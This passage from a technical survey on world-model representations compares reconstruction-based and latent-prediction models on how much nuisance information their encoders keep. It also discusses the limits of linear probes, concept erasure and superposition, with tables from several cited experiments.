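Their main conclusion concerns a different measure, latent rollout consistency, which is the R-squared between the latents a model predicts several steps ahead and those it later computes from the actual observations. One version of TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865 on CartPole with a score of only 0.05 at 30 steps, while LeWorldModel trained on true states scored 0.999 and earned 757. So a model can control well without predicting its latents accurately. But the measure weights each latent coordinate by its variance,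 so it isn't affine invariant. Stretching a well-predicted direction raises the score, which makes small differences between model families hard to interpret.

### The noisy-television experiment

An agent that seeks novelty might get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next image. *VJEPA* borrows this thought experiment's name for a simulation in which a distractor competes with a signal for space in the representation. At each time step the model receives 20 numbers,

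x_t = C·s_t + σ·D·d_t + ε_t,

where s_t is a signal with four components, d_t is a distractor with four components, and ε_t is a little sensor noise. C and D are fixed random matrices. The signal and the distractor change as follows:

s_{t+1} = A·s_t + w_t

d_{t+1} = 0.9·d_t + v_t

A is an orthogonal matrix, so it rotates the signal without shrinking it, and w_t and v_t are random. The experimenter controls the distractor's strength by setting the scale σ between 0 and 8.

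The paper compares five linear models, each with a latent width of 4. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the current observation and reconstructs it. An autoregressive model (AR) compresses the current observation and predicts the next one. The other three predict the next latent vector: a standard JEPA, VJEPA, which predicts a probability distribution, and BJEPA, which combines this distribution with a learned prior. Each cell below gives the signal R-squared and then the noise R-squared on test data:

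| σ | VAE | AR | JEPA | VJEPA | BJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / – | 1.00 / – | 0.93 / – | 1.00 / – | 0.98 / – |
| 1 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.98 / −0.01 | 0.93 / 0.18 | 1.00 / −0.01 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.09 | 0.93 / 0.17 | 1.00 / −0.01 | 0.97 / −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.77 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.92 / 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.76 / 0.34 | 1.00 / −0.01 | 0.99 / −0.01 | 0.90 / 0.16 |
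| 5 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.39 | 1.00 / −0.01 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.91 / 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.24 |

As the distractor grows, the VAE and AR lose the signal and encode the distractor instead, while the three models that predict latents keep most of the signal. *VJEPA* concludes that training a model to reconstruct observations forces it to encode high-variance distractors.

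This result depends largely on the latent width. For independent variables, a linear probe's R-squared values can add up to at most the latent width. With four latents, the average score over the four signal components plus the average over the four distractor components can therefore be at most 1. (Some sums in the table are slightly higher because the paper weights components by variance.) A model can keep the distractor only by losing some of the signal, so the two columns of scores measure nearly the same thing. The paper also proves that the latent-prediction objective does equally well with and without the nuisance, so it allows a model to drop the nuisance but doesn't reward it for doing so.

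The table also comes from a single random seed, and chance seems to have affected the JEPA scores. JEPA's signal score is 0.93 at six of the nine scales. One of those six has no distractor, and at the other five the noise score is 0.17 to 0.19. At σ = 4 and σ = 6, JEPA has a perfect signal score and a noise score of zero. This pattern would fit an encoder that sometimes uses all four latents for the signal and sometimes uses three for the signal and the fourth for one distractor component. Keeping one distractor component out of four would give a noise score of 0.20 to 0.25, depending on whether the probe's target is the next value or the current one. The paper notes that JEPA's score sometimes fell below 0.5 at intermediate scales with other seeds.

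The probe's input and target also differ between the models. It predicts the current signal from the VAE's encoder output and the next signal from the JEPA's predictor output. This hardly affects the signal scores, because the signal is almost perfectly predictable one step ahead and the JEPA's predictor is a 4 × 4 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, a least-squares probe gets the same score from the predictor's output as from the encoder's. But the distractor's current value explains only 81% (0.9²) of the variance in its next value. If the noise probe also targeted the next value for the predictive models, its maximum score would be lower for them than for the VAE.

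### The re-examination by Potapov and colleagues

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, built a similar system and asked why the VAE did so badly. They changed A so that it shrinks the signal slightly at each step. It doesn't in the original system, so the random terms w_t accumulate and the signal's variance keeps growing. That growth probably explains a discrepancy in the original paper, which describes the distractor's variance as up to 64 times the signal's but reports a signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 decibels, a factor of only 1.7. In the modified system, the VAE's signal score fell almost to zero as σ increased, while the JEPA's stayed high.

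The comparison was unequal because the JEPA trains on pairs of successive observations and the VAE does not. Potapov and colleagues gave the VAE a predictor for the next observation, which raised its score to between 0.1 and 0.2 under strong noise. They then removed the reconstruction loss, which left an untrained encoder that projects the observation onto four random directions. This encoder did better than both versions of the VAE, so reconstruction training had made the encoder worse at representing the signal than no training.

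Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the observations vary most, and a linear autoencoder with four latents learns roughly the first four. When σ was small, these four components held the signal. As σ grew, they held the distractor instead, and the signal moved to components 5 to 8. A probe on components 1 to 4 did about as badly as one on the VAE, while a probe on components 5 to 8 did better than one on the JEPA and was more stable under strong noise.

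This works so well because the observations, apart from the small sensor noise, vary in only eight directions, four for the signal and four for the distractor. Once the first four components line up with the distractor, the remaining four contain the part of the signal that the distractor doesn't overlap, which is enough to recover the whole signal. A reconstruction model with eight latents could therefore represent both the signal and the distractor, and its signal and noise R-squared would both be close to 1.

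PCA explains the VAE's failure but can't readily replace it, because choosing components 5 to 8 requires knowing which ones hold the signal. Potapov and colleagues therefore built a gated autoencoder, which reconstructs the observation from more than four latents and learns to select the four most useful for prediction. It outperformed the JEPA except when σ was 0. Then the unused distractor directions are constant and so perfectly predictable, and the gate may select them.

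The original experiment supports only the claim that a model with four latents tends to encode this signal when trained to predict latents, and whatever varies most when trained to reconstruct observations. The re-examination shows that the VAE's low signal score results from combining reconstruction with too few latents, and that reconstruction can be part of a successful model. It doesn't show that reconstruction discards nuisances, because Potapov and colleagues probed only for the signal. Neither paper reports how much of the distractor a JEPA with eight latents keeps. Measuring this would test abstraction more directly, because the encoder would have to leave out the distractor despite having room for it.

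### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Train the models at the same latent width, or at several widths, and plot relevant and nuisance scores against width. Cutting a wide representation down with PCA is a poor substitute, because it removes low-variance directions that may hold the nuisance. For released models that nobody can retrain, report the score of an untrained encoder with the same architecture and width.
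- Decide on the layer, the time step and the number of frames before looking at the scores. If one model needs a windowed probe, report its single-vector score too.
- Use an affine-invariant family of probes and the same number of training samples for every model. Tune any penalty separately for each encoder and variable, and check that the widest model's score has levelled off.
- Test all models on the same episodes, rendered at whatever resolution each one needs. R-squared then has the same denominator for every model, and one can compare errors episode by episode.
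- Train several encoders per method and calculate intervals over these training runs. With four runs, a standard 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.6 standard deviations either way. A simple bootstrap over four runs gives an interval roughly half as wide, which is too narrow.
- If the models come from different environments, compare scores normalized by headroom (conditional U for nuisances) instead of raw R-squared values.

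## Which nuisances trained models keep in image and control experiments

The models in the noisy-television simulation had only four latents, so they could keep the distractor only by losing part of the signal. Models of images and robots usually have room for both, and what they keep depends more on their training objective. Mikulasch and Zenke provide the most direct evidence: they prove what a common family of training methods should recover, then use linear probes to measure which relevant and nuisance variables the trained encoders kept.

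### What the recovery theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns models that predict a latent vector z from an encoded context z_c, such as earlier frames and actions. With a Gaussian predictor, training roughly maximizes

H(z) − average of |z − μ(z_c)|² / (2σ²),

where μ(z_c) is the prediction, σ is the size of error that the predictor expects, and H(z) is the entropy of the latent vectors. The error term rewards accurate prediction. The entropy term rewards vectors that spread out, which prevents collapse.

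Mikulasch and Zenke call a nuisance n private if it is independent of the context once the signal s is known. A background colour that the simulator redraws at random for every frame is private, but a background video isn't, because its earlier frames help predict the next one.

The signal may be partly random too, as when gusts of wind push a robot arm. Neither the gusts nor a private nuisance can be predicted, so one might expect a model to confuse them. The difference is that the context changes which signal values are likely and tells the model nothing about the nuisance. For Gaussian signals, the theorem states that if training reaches its ideal optimum, and if different contexts shift the signal in every direction, then

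s = Az + b

for some matrix A and vector b. A linear probe would recover the signal perfectly.

The proof uses the ratio of an outcome's likelihoods in two contexts. If z keeps all the information the context gives about s, this ratio must be the same whether computed from s or z. For Gaussians with a fixed covariance, the log of this ratio is linear in the variable. Each pair of contexts therefore gives one linear equation linking s and z, and enough different contexts give enough equations to solve for s.

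### Why a wide representation can keep the nuisance

If z has as many dimensions as s, the matrix A is invertible and z can't contain any other information. If z has more dimensions than s, Mikulasch and Zenke prove that an invertible linear map splits it into s and a remainder v, which is independent of both the signal and the context.

The objective favours filling v with nuisance information. Suppose a spare coordinate contains only unpredictable Gaussian variation with standard deviation τ. Apart from a constant, it adds

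ln τ − τ²/(2σ²)

to the objective. This is largest when τ = σ and falls without limit as τ approaches 0, so leaving the coordinate empty is the worst option. Because the encoder is deterministic and v is independent of s, any variation in v has to come from n. At the ideal optimum, a representation wider than the signal must therefore contain some nuisance information, although a linear probe may miss it if v depends on n nonlinearly.

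Training has to estimate the entropy from a batch of data, and Mikulasch and Zenke compare four estimators. KDE fits a smooth density to the batch, and kNN uses distances between nearest neighbours. Logdet uses the determinant of the covariance matrix, which gives the exact entropy only for Gaussian latents. The Stein estimator computes the gradient of the entropy without estimating the density.

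Mikulasch and Zenke tested the effect of latent width on simulated data with five signal and five private nuisance variables. With four latents, three of the estimators gave a signal R-squared of about 0.79, as expected if four latents hold four of the five signal variables. With widths from 8 to 128 latents, the same three scored at least 0.95. They therefore suggest choosing a representation wider than the signal, to reduce the risk of losing part of it. But they measured only the signal in this test, so it doesn't show how much nuisance information the wider representations retain.

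### Rendered objects under a spotlight

The experiment on Causal3DIdent, the set of rendered objects, measured both. In one setting, the relevant variables were the spotlight's position and hue and the background's hue. Their values in the second image of each pair had a correlation of about 0.9 with those in the first. The object's position, rotation, hue and class varied at random. A standard image network, ResNet-18, encoded each image into 10 numbers, which left seven dimensions more than the three relevant variables needed. These are the linear R-squared values, averaged over five training runs:

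| Variable | KDE | kNN | Logdet | Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight position (relevant) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Spotlight hue (relevant) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Background hue (relevant) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object position, x | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Object position, y | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| Object position, z | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Object rotation, three angles | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
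| Object hue | 0.42 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.43 |

The object's y-position scored 0.64 with the Stein estimator and −0.01 with logdet, although the images and encoder architecture were the same. Subtracting the mean nuisance score from the mean relevant score gives 0.86 for logdet and 0.73 for Stein, so logdet looks more abstract. But logdet also lost much of the spotlight's hue, which the other three kept.

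Correlations between the nuisance and relevant variables don't explain the high nuisance scores. A linear probe on the logdet representation recovers the spotlight's position and the background's hue almost perfectly but can't predict the object's position at all. These two relevant variables must therefore have almost no linear relation to the object's position, so a linear probe given only them would score close to zero on it. Mikulasch and Zenke suggest that object position tends to survive because the encoder is a convolutional network, which processes images patch by patch.

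The scores of partly retained nuisances varied much more between runs than the other scores, so 0.64 may not describe a typical run. Batch size also differed between the estimators (64 for logdet, 256 for KDE and kNN), so the comparison does not isolate the estimator's effect.

Logdet's result is also surprising given the theory, because seven spare dimensions should contain something. Nonlinear probes couldn't recover the object's position, rotation or hue from them either. The spare dimensions may have collapsed, or they may encode something the probes didn't test for, such as the object's class.

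In the reverse setting, the object's position, rotation and hue were relevant, so only three dimensions were spare. The spotlight's hue scored about 0 with every estimator, and its position scored 0.15 with logdet and about 0 with the others. But the background's hue scored 0.24 with KDE, 0.54 with kNN and 0.37 with Stein. With kNN, one of the object's rotation angles scored 0.24, so the encoder retained it less well than the background's hue, even though the angle was relevant.

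### A hopping robot with changing colours and cameras

Mikulasch and Zenke also trained world models on a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot driven by a pretrained controller. In every frame, 12 random numbers changed the robot's colours, the lighting, the camera's position and field of view, and the background. The relevant variables were seven positions and seven velocities. They trained the models on 100,000 sequences of eight frames and used a latent width of 16.

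A linear probe could read the robot's state from models that only predicted latents, though how well depended on the estimator. The R-squared for position was 0.87 with logdet, 0.85 with Stein, 0.77 with kNN and 0.58 with KDE. At a width of 128 dimensions, it rose to 0.94 with Stein and fell to 0.22 with KDE. The researchers measured velocity from the predictor's memory.

The result reversed when an image decoder was added and the latents also had to reconstruct the image. Probes could no longer recover the hopper's state, but they consistently recovered some of the nuisance variables. Training the decoder to predict the next image instead did no better. Mikulasch and Zenke attribute the failure to the decoder's squared-error loss, which amounts to a simple Gaussian model of the image and can't describe complex nuisances. A more flexible decoder might do better, but it would have to learn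 how the nuisances behave, which isn't necessary for modelling the hopper.

### An irrelevant position that DreamerV3 keeps

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) make a second comparison of this kind in *STARWM*. They built a small environment, NoisyShape, in which a coloured shape appears on a frame from a natural video. Four actions change the shape, size and colour. The simulator redraws the shape's position and the background at random at every step, and the rewards are pure noise.

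DreamerV3 has to redraw the whole image from its latent state, so that state needs to encode the object's position. In StarWM, an attention module selects image regions that help to infer the agent's actions or that stay similar from one frame to the next, and only the contents of these regions enter the latent state. The decoder gets the background from a separate stream and the object's position from the attention map, so the latent state doesn't have to contain either.

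Zhang and colleagues probed the 1,536 numbers of each model's latent state with a small neural network. The table converts their squared errors for position into approximate R-squared values by comparing them with the error of always guessing the centre, 0.071. It also shows how accurately a probe could identify the shape, both from the encoded frame and after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead without seeing new frames:

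| Model | Position error | Approximate R² | Shape, encoded | Shape, 15 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.006 | 0.92 | 69% | 29% |
| R2-Dreamer (no image decoder) | 0.028 | 0.61 | 38% | 25% |
| DreamerV3 with a separate background stream | 0.068 | 0.04 | 40% | 25% |
| StarWM | 0.066 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Guessing | 0.071 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

DreamerV3 kept the irrelevant position almost completely and lost much of the relevant shape. The version with only a separate background stream had the lowest position score, but it also lost most of the shape information, so its low position score doesn't indicate abstraction. StarWM is the only model in the table that kept the shape and dropped the position. The probe was nonlinear, so StarWM's low position score is stronger evidence of this than a low score from a linear probe would be. R2-Dreamer has no decoder but still kept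 much of the position, so removing the decoder isn't enough to remove a nuisance.

### Robustness tests that don't probe the nuisance

The paper *World Models with Configurable Perception* introduces ConfigWM, which receives an instruction such as "red ball" with each image. Its encoder learns to map a cluttered image to the representation of a clean image that shows only the named object and its surroundings. The tests used versions of TwoRoom, PushT and Cube with as many as eight added moving distractors that resembled the target and followed paths recorded in other episodes.

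Linear probes on ConfigWM's 192-dimensional state predicted the task's physical quantities almost as well with eight distractors as with none. The average correlation fell by 0.005, compared with an average of 0.497 for the other models. However, the probes covered only task-relevant variables, so they don't show whether the encoder dropped the distractors.

Two other tests suggest that ConfigWM does suppress distractors. In the first, planning success fell from 67.8% to 31.6% when the instruction named the wrong object, close to the 29.1% of a random policy. The state therefore contained little that the planner could use about objects the instruction hadn't named. In the second, the researchers used an image-editing model to add irrelevant objects to real photographs and trained linear classifiers to detect which image patches contained them. Average precision fell from 0.55 for the original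 image encoders to 0.37 for the ConfigWM versions, while precision for task-relevant regions hardly changed (0.61 and 0.60). Chance precision equals the share of patches that the distractors cover, which is probably small for one or two added objects. A precision of 0.37 is therefore probably still above chance, so ConfigWM seems to have weakened the distractor information without removing it.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, measured the effect of the background on distances between latent vectors. Their model, VIBES, uses no image decoder. It learns a latent state that predicts rewards and contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next latent state. To enforce the second condition, training compares a predictor that receives the current latent state and action with one that receives the whole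 history. If the second predicts the next state better, the current latent state is missing useful information from the past.

They tested VIBES on two robot tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap, in front of indoor scenes. Each episode used one of 88 scenes. For every frame, they found the five nearest latent vectors from other episodes and counted how many had the same background:

| Task | VIBES | DreamerV3 | Chance |
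|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | 8.0% | 40.9% | 1.1% |
| Turn Faucet | 5.6% | 41.0% | 1.1% |

The background had much less influence on distances in VIBES than in DreamerV3, though still more than chance. But we can't infer the background's R-squared from distances, as the earlier example of a tiny encoding showed. Keeping the background didn't visibly harm control. DreamerV3 had slightly higher average returns on both tasks, although the differences weren't statistically significant and it used about three times as many parameters.

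The training objective of VIBES doesn't reward dropping the background, since an encoder that preserved the full history would satisfy it equally well. Freed and colleagues instead credit the model's bottleneck with removing the background. The latent state has 50 dimensions, a mean vector of length 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. By the standard formula for a Gaussian channel, it can carry up to about 190 bits per step, while identifying one of 88 scenes takes fewer than 7. The bottleneck therefore has more than enough capacity to encode the background, and doing so would only slightly reduce the precision of the other information in the state.

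### Why predictable distractors are the hard case

The direct comparisons all show that models that must reconstruct the whole image from their latent state keep nuisances. Models that predict latents can more easily drop a nuisance that changes at random in every frame, because encoding it doesn't improve their predictions the way encoding a predictable nuisance does.

The size of this incentive is easy to calculate in the Gaussian case. If a variable's values at successive steps have correlation λ, a latent that encodes it adds

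−½ ln(1 − λ²)

nats to the predictive information that training maximizes. Mikulasch and Zenke tested such nuisances with five latents, five signal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and five nuisance variables, two of which were predictable to varying degrees. Each signal variable was worth 0.83 nats. The table shows the value of a predictable nuisance and the average scores for two of the estimators:

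| Nuisance correlation λ | Value in nats | Signal / nuisance R², logdet | Signal / nuisance R², Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.998 / 0.000 | 0.995 / 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.998 / 0.000 | 0.995 / 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.998 / 0.000 | 0.916 / 0.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.878 / 0.293 | 0.837 / 0.394 |

At a nuisance correlation of 0.8, the nuisance displaced part of the signal. For logdet, the scores of all seven predictable variables add up to 4.98, close to the five available dimensions. The nuisance scores varied widely between runs. Each signal variable was worth more than a nuisance variable, so the runs that kept the nuisance had not reached the best solution. With more latents, the best solution would include both. With a nuisance correlation above 0.9, it would favour the nuisance even if there were too few latents for both.

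A loss of this kind can also drop information that is relevant to the task but hard to predict. When Mikulasch and Zenke reduced the correlation of one signal variable from 0.9 to 0.5 in another simulation, its R-squared fell from 0.998 to zero with logdet and from 0.989 to 0.886 with kNN.

A background that stays fixed for a whole episode is the extreme case, because the value of encoding it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues trained JEPAs on images of a moving dot and probed the representations for the dot's location. The JEPAs matched or outperformed reconstruction models when the background noise changed at every step, but failed when it stayed fixed.

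Training on distractors may teach a model to encode them. In the tests from *World Models with Configurable Perception*, LeWorldModel solved 81% of clean PushT tasks. With one moving distractor, it solved 22% if it had trained on clean images and 4% if it had trained with the distractor. But a model built on a frozen image encoder improved from 47% to 93% on TwoRoom when it trained with one distractor. Only the layers after the encoder could adapt, so the encoder couldn't learn to represent the distractor any better.

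Predictable content can also displace information the task needs. Zhang and colleagues added a second object to NoisyShape that stayed in place throughout each episode and that no action could affect. StarWM kept the object's position with an R-squared of 0.80 when the background changed at random, but only 0.13 when the background played as a continuous video. One of StarWM's training signals favours whatever stays similar within an episode and differs between episodes, which describes the video as well as the object. They point out that observations alone don't show whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task. On Reacher, where the goal is such an object, adding reward prediction to the attention module raised the return with video backgrounds from 391 to 789.

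VIBES also relies on rewards, and its objective has no term that encourages the encoder to spread out its latents. Encoding a scene that stays fixed for the whole episode therefore doesn't improve the objective unless the scene helps predict rewards. But the representation suits only one reward function, so a new task may need information that the encoder has dropped.

Whether predictable or random backgrounds hurt performance more depends on the method. On a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, R2-Dreamer earned 936 with continuous video and 158 with randomly ordered frames, while DreamerV3 earned 327 and 517. Training lasted three times as long with continuous video, so part of R2-Dreamer's advantage there may come from the extra training. These are returns rather than probe scores, but they show that a test with only one type of distractor can rank two models in the opposite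 order from a test with another type.

Latent-action models have the opposite weakness, in that they can retain changes nobody could have predicted, such as random background movement. They learn from videos without action labels by compressing the change between two frames into a short code that helps predict the second frame from the first. Because the code comes from both frames, it can include these unpredictable changes. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues found that background distractors made such codes much less useful on the Distracting Control Suite. Supplying the true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data improved later control performance about fourfold.

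## What a low nuisance score leaves open

In the experiment with rendered objects, one of Mikulasch and Zenke's encoders had linear nuisance scores between −0.02 and 0.00. With unlimited data, a score of zero means that no coordinate of z covaries with the nuisance. This condition is much weaker than I(z; n) = 0, and an encoder can meet it while retaining all the information about the nuisance.

### What a score of zero means

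Let c be the column of covariances between z and n. With the best intercept, a probe with weights w has a mean squared error of

Var(n) − 2w·c + wᵀ Cov(z) w.

If c = 0, the middle term vanishes. The last term can't be negative, so no probe beats w = 0, which always guesses the mean. If c is not zero, we can set w = t·c for a small positive t. The middle term lowers the error by 2t|c|², while the last term raises it only in proportion to t², so the probe beats the mean when t is small enough. The R-squared of the best linear probe is therefore zero exactly when c = 0.

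*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations, proves a broader result for categories. If the average of z is the same in every category, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. The converse also holds. The paper calls this condition linear guardedness. Equal averages are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality, which implies that a probe's average loss within a category is at least the loss of its average prediction there. When the averages of z are equal, the probe's average prediction is the same in every category, so a constant guess does at least as well.

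Scores based on ranking are an exception, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for AUROC. Suppose z is a single number that is 0 when a texture is absent. When the texture is present, z is 1 in 90% of frames and −9 in the rest. z averages 0 with or without the texture, but ranking frames by z puts a textured frame above a plain one 90% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.9. A logistic probe fitted to a finite sample would give z a tiny weight of random sign, so its AUROC would be near 0.9 if the weight is positive and near 0.1 if it is negative.

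It takes very little editing to bring a linear score down to zero. For a single nuisance, the smallest edit that *LEACE* derives is

z′ = z − c·(n̂ − n̄) / (cᵀ Cov(z)⁻¹ c),

where n̂ is the linear probe's prediction and n̄ the mean of n. This removes one dimension. A vector of 192 numbers keeps the other 191, including whatever they contain about the nuisance in nonlinear form. In a test on the language model BERT, removing 17 dimensions was enough to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from linear probes.

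### A nuisance hidden behind a random sign

A two-dimensional example shows how much a linear probe can miss. Let b be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the background brightness n, and let

z = (b, b·n).

The coordinate b has zero covariance with the brightness n because the two are independent. The covariance of the other coordinate, b·n, with n is E[b]·E[n²] − E[b]·E[n]², which is also zero because b averages to zero. The nuisance R-squared of a linear probe is therefore 0. But b² = 1, so multiplying the two coordinates gives b²·n = n, and z determines the brightness exactly.

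The sign b could be any two-valued property of the frame, such as whether the robot arm points left or right. Two frames with the same b lie as far apart as their brightness values, so brightness distorts the distances a planner compares as much as if the encoder had stored n itself. This is the reverse of the tiny encoding described earlier, which had an R-squared of 1 and almost no effect on distances.

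The next layer of a network could also recover n easily. If n lies between −M and M, then

n = |z₂ + M·z₁| − M,

and a network can compute the absolute value with two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can detect this particular encoding by fitting separate probes to frames with the arm on the left and frames with the arm on the right. Each probe would score 1.

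Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a similar arrangement to show what a classifier can extract from guarded data. They place one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane and give opposite quadrants the same label. No linear classifier can predict the label better than chance. But a four-class softmax classifier can identify the quadrant, and a second linear classifier can then predict the label from the first one's output. They prove that a two-class classifier can't leak a two-valued attribute this way, under certain assumptions, but a classifier with more classes can leak it completely.

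### What nonlinear probes found in trained models

Mikulasch and Zenke repeated their probes of the rendered objects with small neural networks. The table compares some of the nuisance scores:

| Nuisance | Entropy estimator | Linear R² | Network R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position, x | logdet | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Object position, x | Stein | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Object hue | kNN | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Object hue | Stein | 0.43 | 0.60 |
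| Background hue | Stein | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight position | KDE | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Spotlight position | logdet | 0.15 | 0.17 |

A linear probe would have suggested that the object's x-position was nearly gone from the Stein encoder's output, but a network could predict more than a quarter of the position's variance from it. The relevant variables can't easily explain the network's score, because the logdet encoder retained most of them and a network could not predict the x-position from that encoder's output at all.

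The results for the spotlight's position are less clear. Its network scores were between 0.12 and 0.17 for all four estimators, even though the linear scores differed. That could mean the relevant variables, which all four encoders largely kept, slightly predict the spotlight's position in a nonlinear way. This is another reason to estimate the floor with a flexible model.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, reports a much larger gap for a relevant variable. One model in the paper, DIAMOND, generates game frames by gradually removing noise from an image. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a small network scored 0.91. Zhang attributes the gap to skip connections, which carry information from early layers directly to later ones, where it mixes nonlinearly with other information.

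Overfitting probably explains part of the gap. With unlimited data, the best linear probe can't score below zero, but the study's shuffled-label control for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.51. All the linear probes used the same fixed ridge penalty, so a probe with a better-tuned penalty might have found some linear information in that layer. The result also didn't carry over to the game Pong, where a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the best linear score from any layer of DIAMOND was 0.81, compared with 0.91 for the best network. For IRIS, the other model in the study, the scores were 0.85 and 0.91.

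### Attributes that adversarial training seemed to remove

Fairness researchers had already encountered falsely low scores when they tried to remove attributes such as race and gender from text representations. The standard method trains an encoder to produce a representation z from which an adversary, a small network trained alongside it, cannot predict the attribute. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether the attribute is gone when the adversary performs at chance level.

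Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. In the sentiment model, the adversary's accuracy at predicting the author's race fell to 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict race from its output, and this network reached 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the accuracy was 59.7%. In the model that predicted mentions, a new network identified race with 63.1% accuracy.

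The method did remove some information, because the corresponding accuracies were higher without an adversary, at 64.5% for the sentiment model and 71.5% for the mention model. Larger adversaries, a heavier adversarial penalty and several adversaries at once helped to varying degrees, but none removed all the information.

The new network had the same architecture as the adversary, so the gap isn't due to a more powerful probe. A likely reason is that the adversary trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the new network trained on fixed vectors. A nuisance score should therefore come from a fresh probe on a frozen encoder rather than from an adversary used in training.

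Changing the probe's architecture can expose more nuisance information. Xu and colleagues trained representations on three fairness datasets to hide an attribute from one type of neural network, then tested them with other types. The other types usually recovered more of the attribute than the type used in training. This matters for any model trained with a penalty on linear predictability, because its linear nuisance score will be low by design and only other types of probe can provide independent evidence.

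### Too many variables for the available dimensions

A network may represent more variables than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of two variables that share one dimension to explain how superposition limits linear probes. Suppose n₁ marks a bird in the background and n₂ marks a car. Each is 1 in 1% of frames and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the encoder outputs z = n₁ − n₂.

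The best linear probe for the bird has an R-squared of 0.5, because half the variance of z comes from the car. A nonlinear rule that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise has an R-squared of 0.99. It is wrong only when both objects are present, which happens in one frame out of 10,000.

Linear scores fall as the number of variables grows, because the latent width limits their sum. The scores for 1,000 independent distractors sharing 192 dimensions can't average more than about 0.19, even if a nonlinear decoder could recover all of them. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains that multiplying the whole representation by a constant doesn't help, because the interference from other variables grows by the same factor as the signal.

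*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between linear representation, in which z is a weighted sum of the variables, and linear accessibility, in which a linear map can recover them. For a million possible concepts with 100 active at a time, the paper calculates that nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The calculation leaves out constants, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. The paper also shows that a linear probe can work perfectly on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones.

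Nonlinear recovery requires most variables to be zero most of the time. Superposition is therefore a plausible explanation for low scores on distracting objects that rarely appear, but not for low scores on background brightness, which is nonzero in every frame.

### Several time steps, small samples and missing labels

A probe on one latent vector can miss information that is spread across several, such as the velocity of a background object. Zhang lists this as a limitation of probing single frames when the model works on sequences.

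Information about a nuisance that stays the same throughout an episode can also accumulate across frames. Suppose one latent coordinate contains the background brightness plus noise that is drawn independently in each frame and has 19 times the variance of the brightness. A probe on one vector scores 0.05, while a probe on the average over 3 frames scores 0.14, and over 50 frames 0.72. A predictor with memory could do the same averaging, so the nuisance probe should receive as many vectors as the predictor does.

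Small samples and strong ridge penalties can hide a nuisance too, as explained earlier. For an unpenalized probe, there is a simple threshold. If the latent coordinates are roughly Gaussian, its expected held-out score is positive only when the true R-squared is greater than about

D / (N − 1),

where D is the latent width and N the number of independent training samples. With 192 dimensions and 800 samples, the threshold is 0.24. An encoder that kept a fifth of the variance in brightness would therefore be expected to score below zero.

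A probe can test for a nuisance only if the nuisance is labelled. Mikulasch and Zenke's nuisance scores for the hopper experiment exclude the background's high-dimensional pattern of coloured noise, so those scores don't show whether the encoders kept it.

A simulator can partly solve this problem by rendering each frame a second time with the same relevant variables and new values for everything else. If the encoder always outputs the same vector for both versions, z depends only on the relevant variables, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could extract more than those variables carry. If the vectors differ, z depends on at least one nuisance variable, although the difference doesn't identify which one.

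### Why a stronger probe doesn't settle the question

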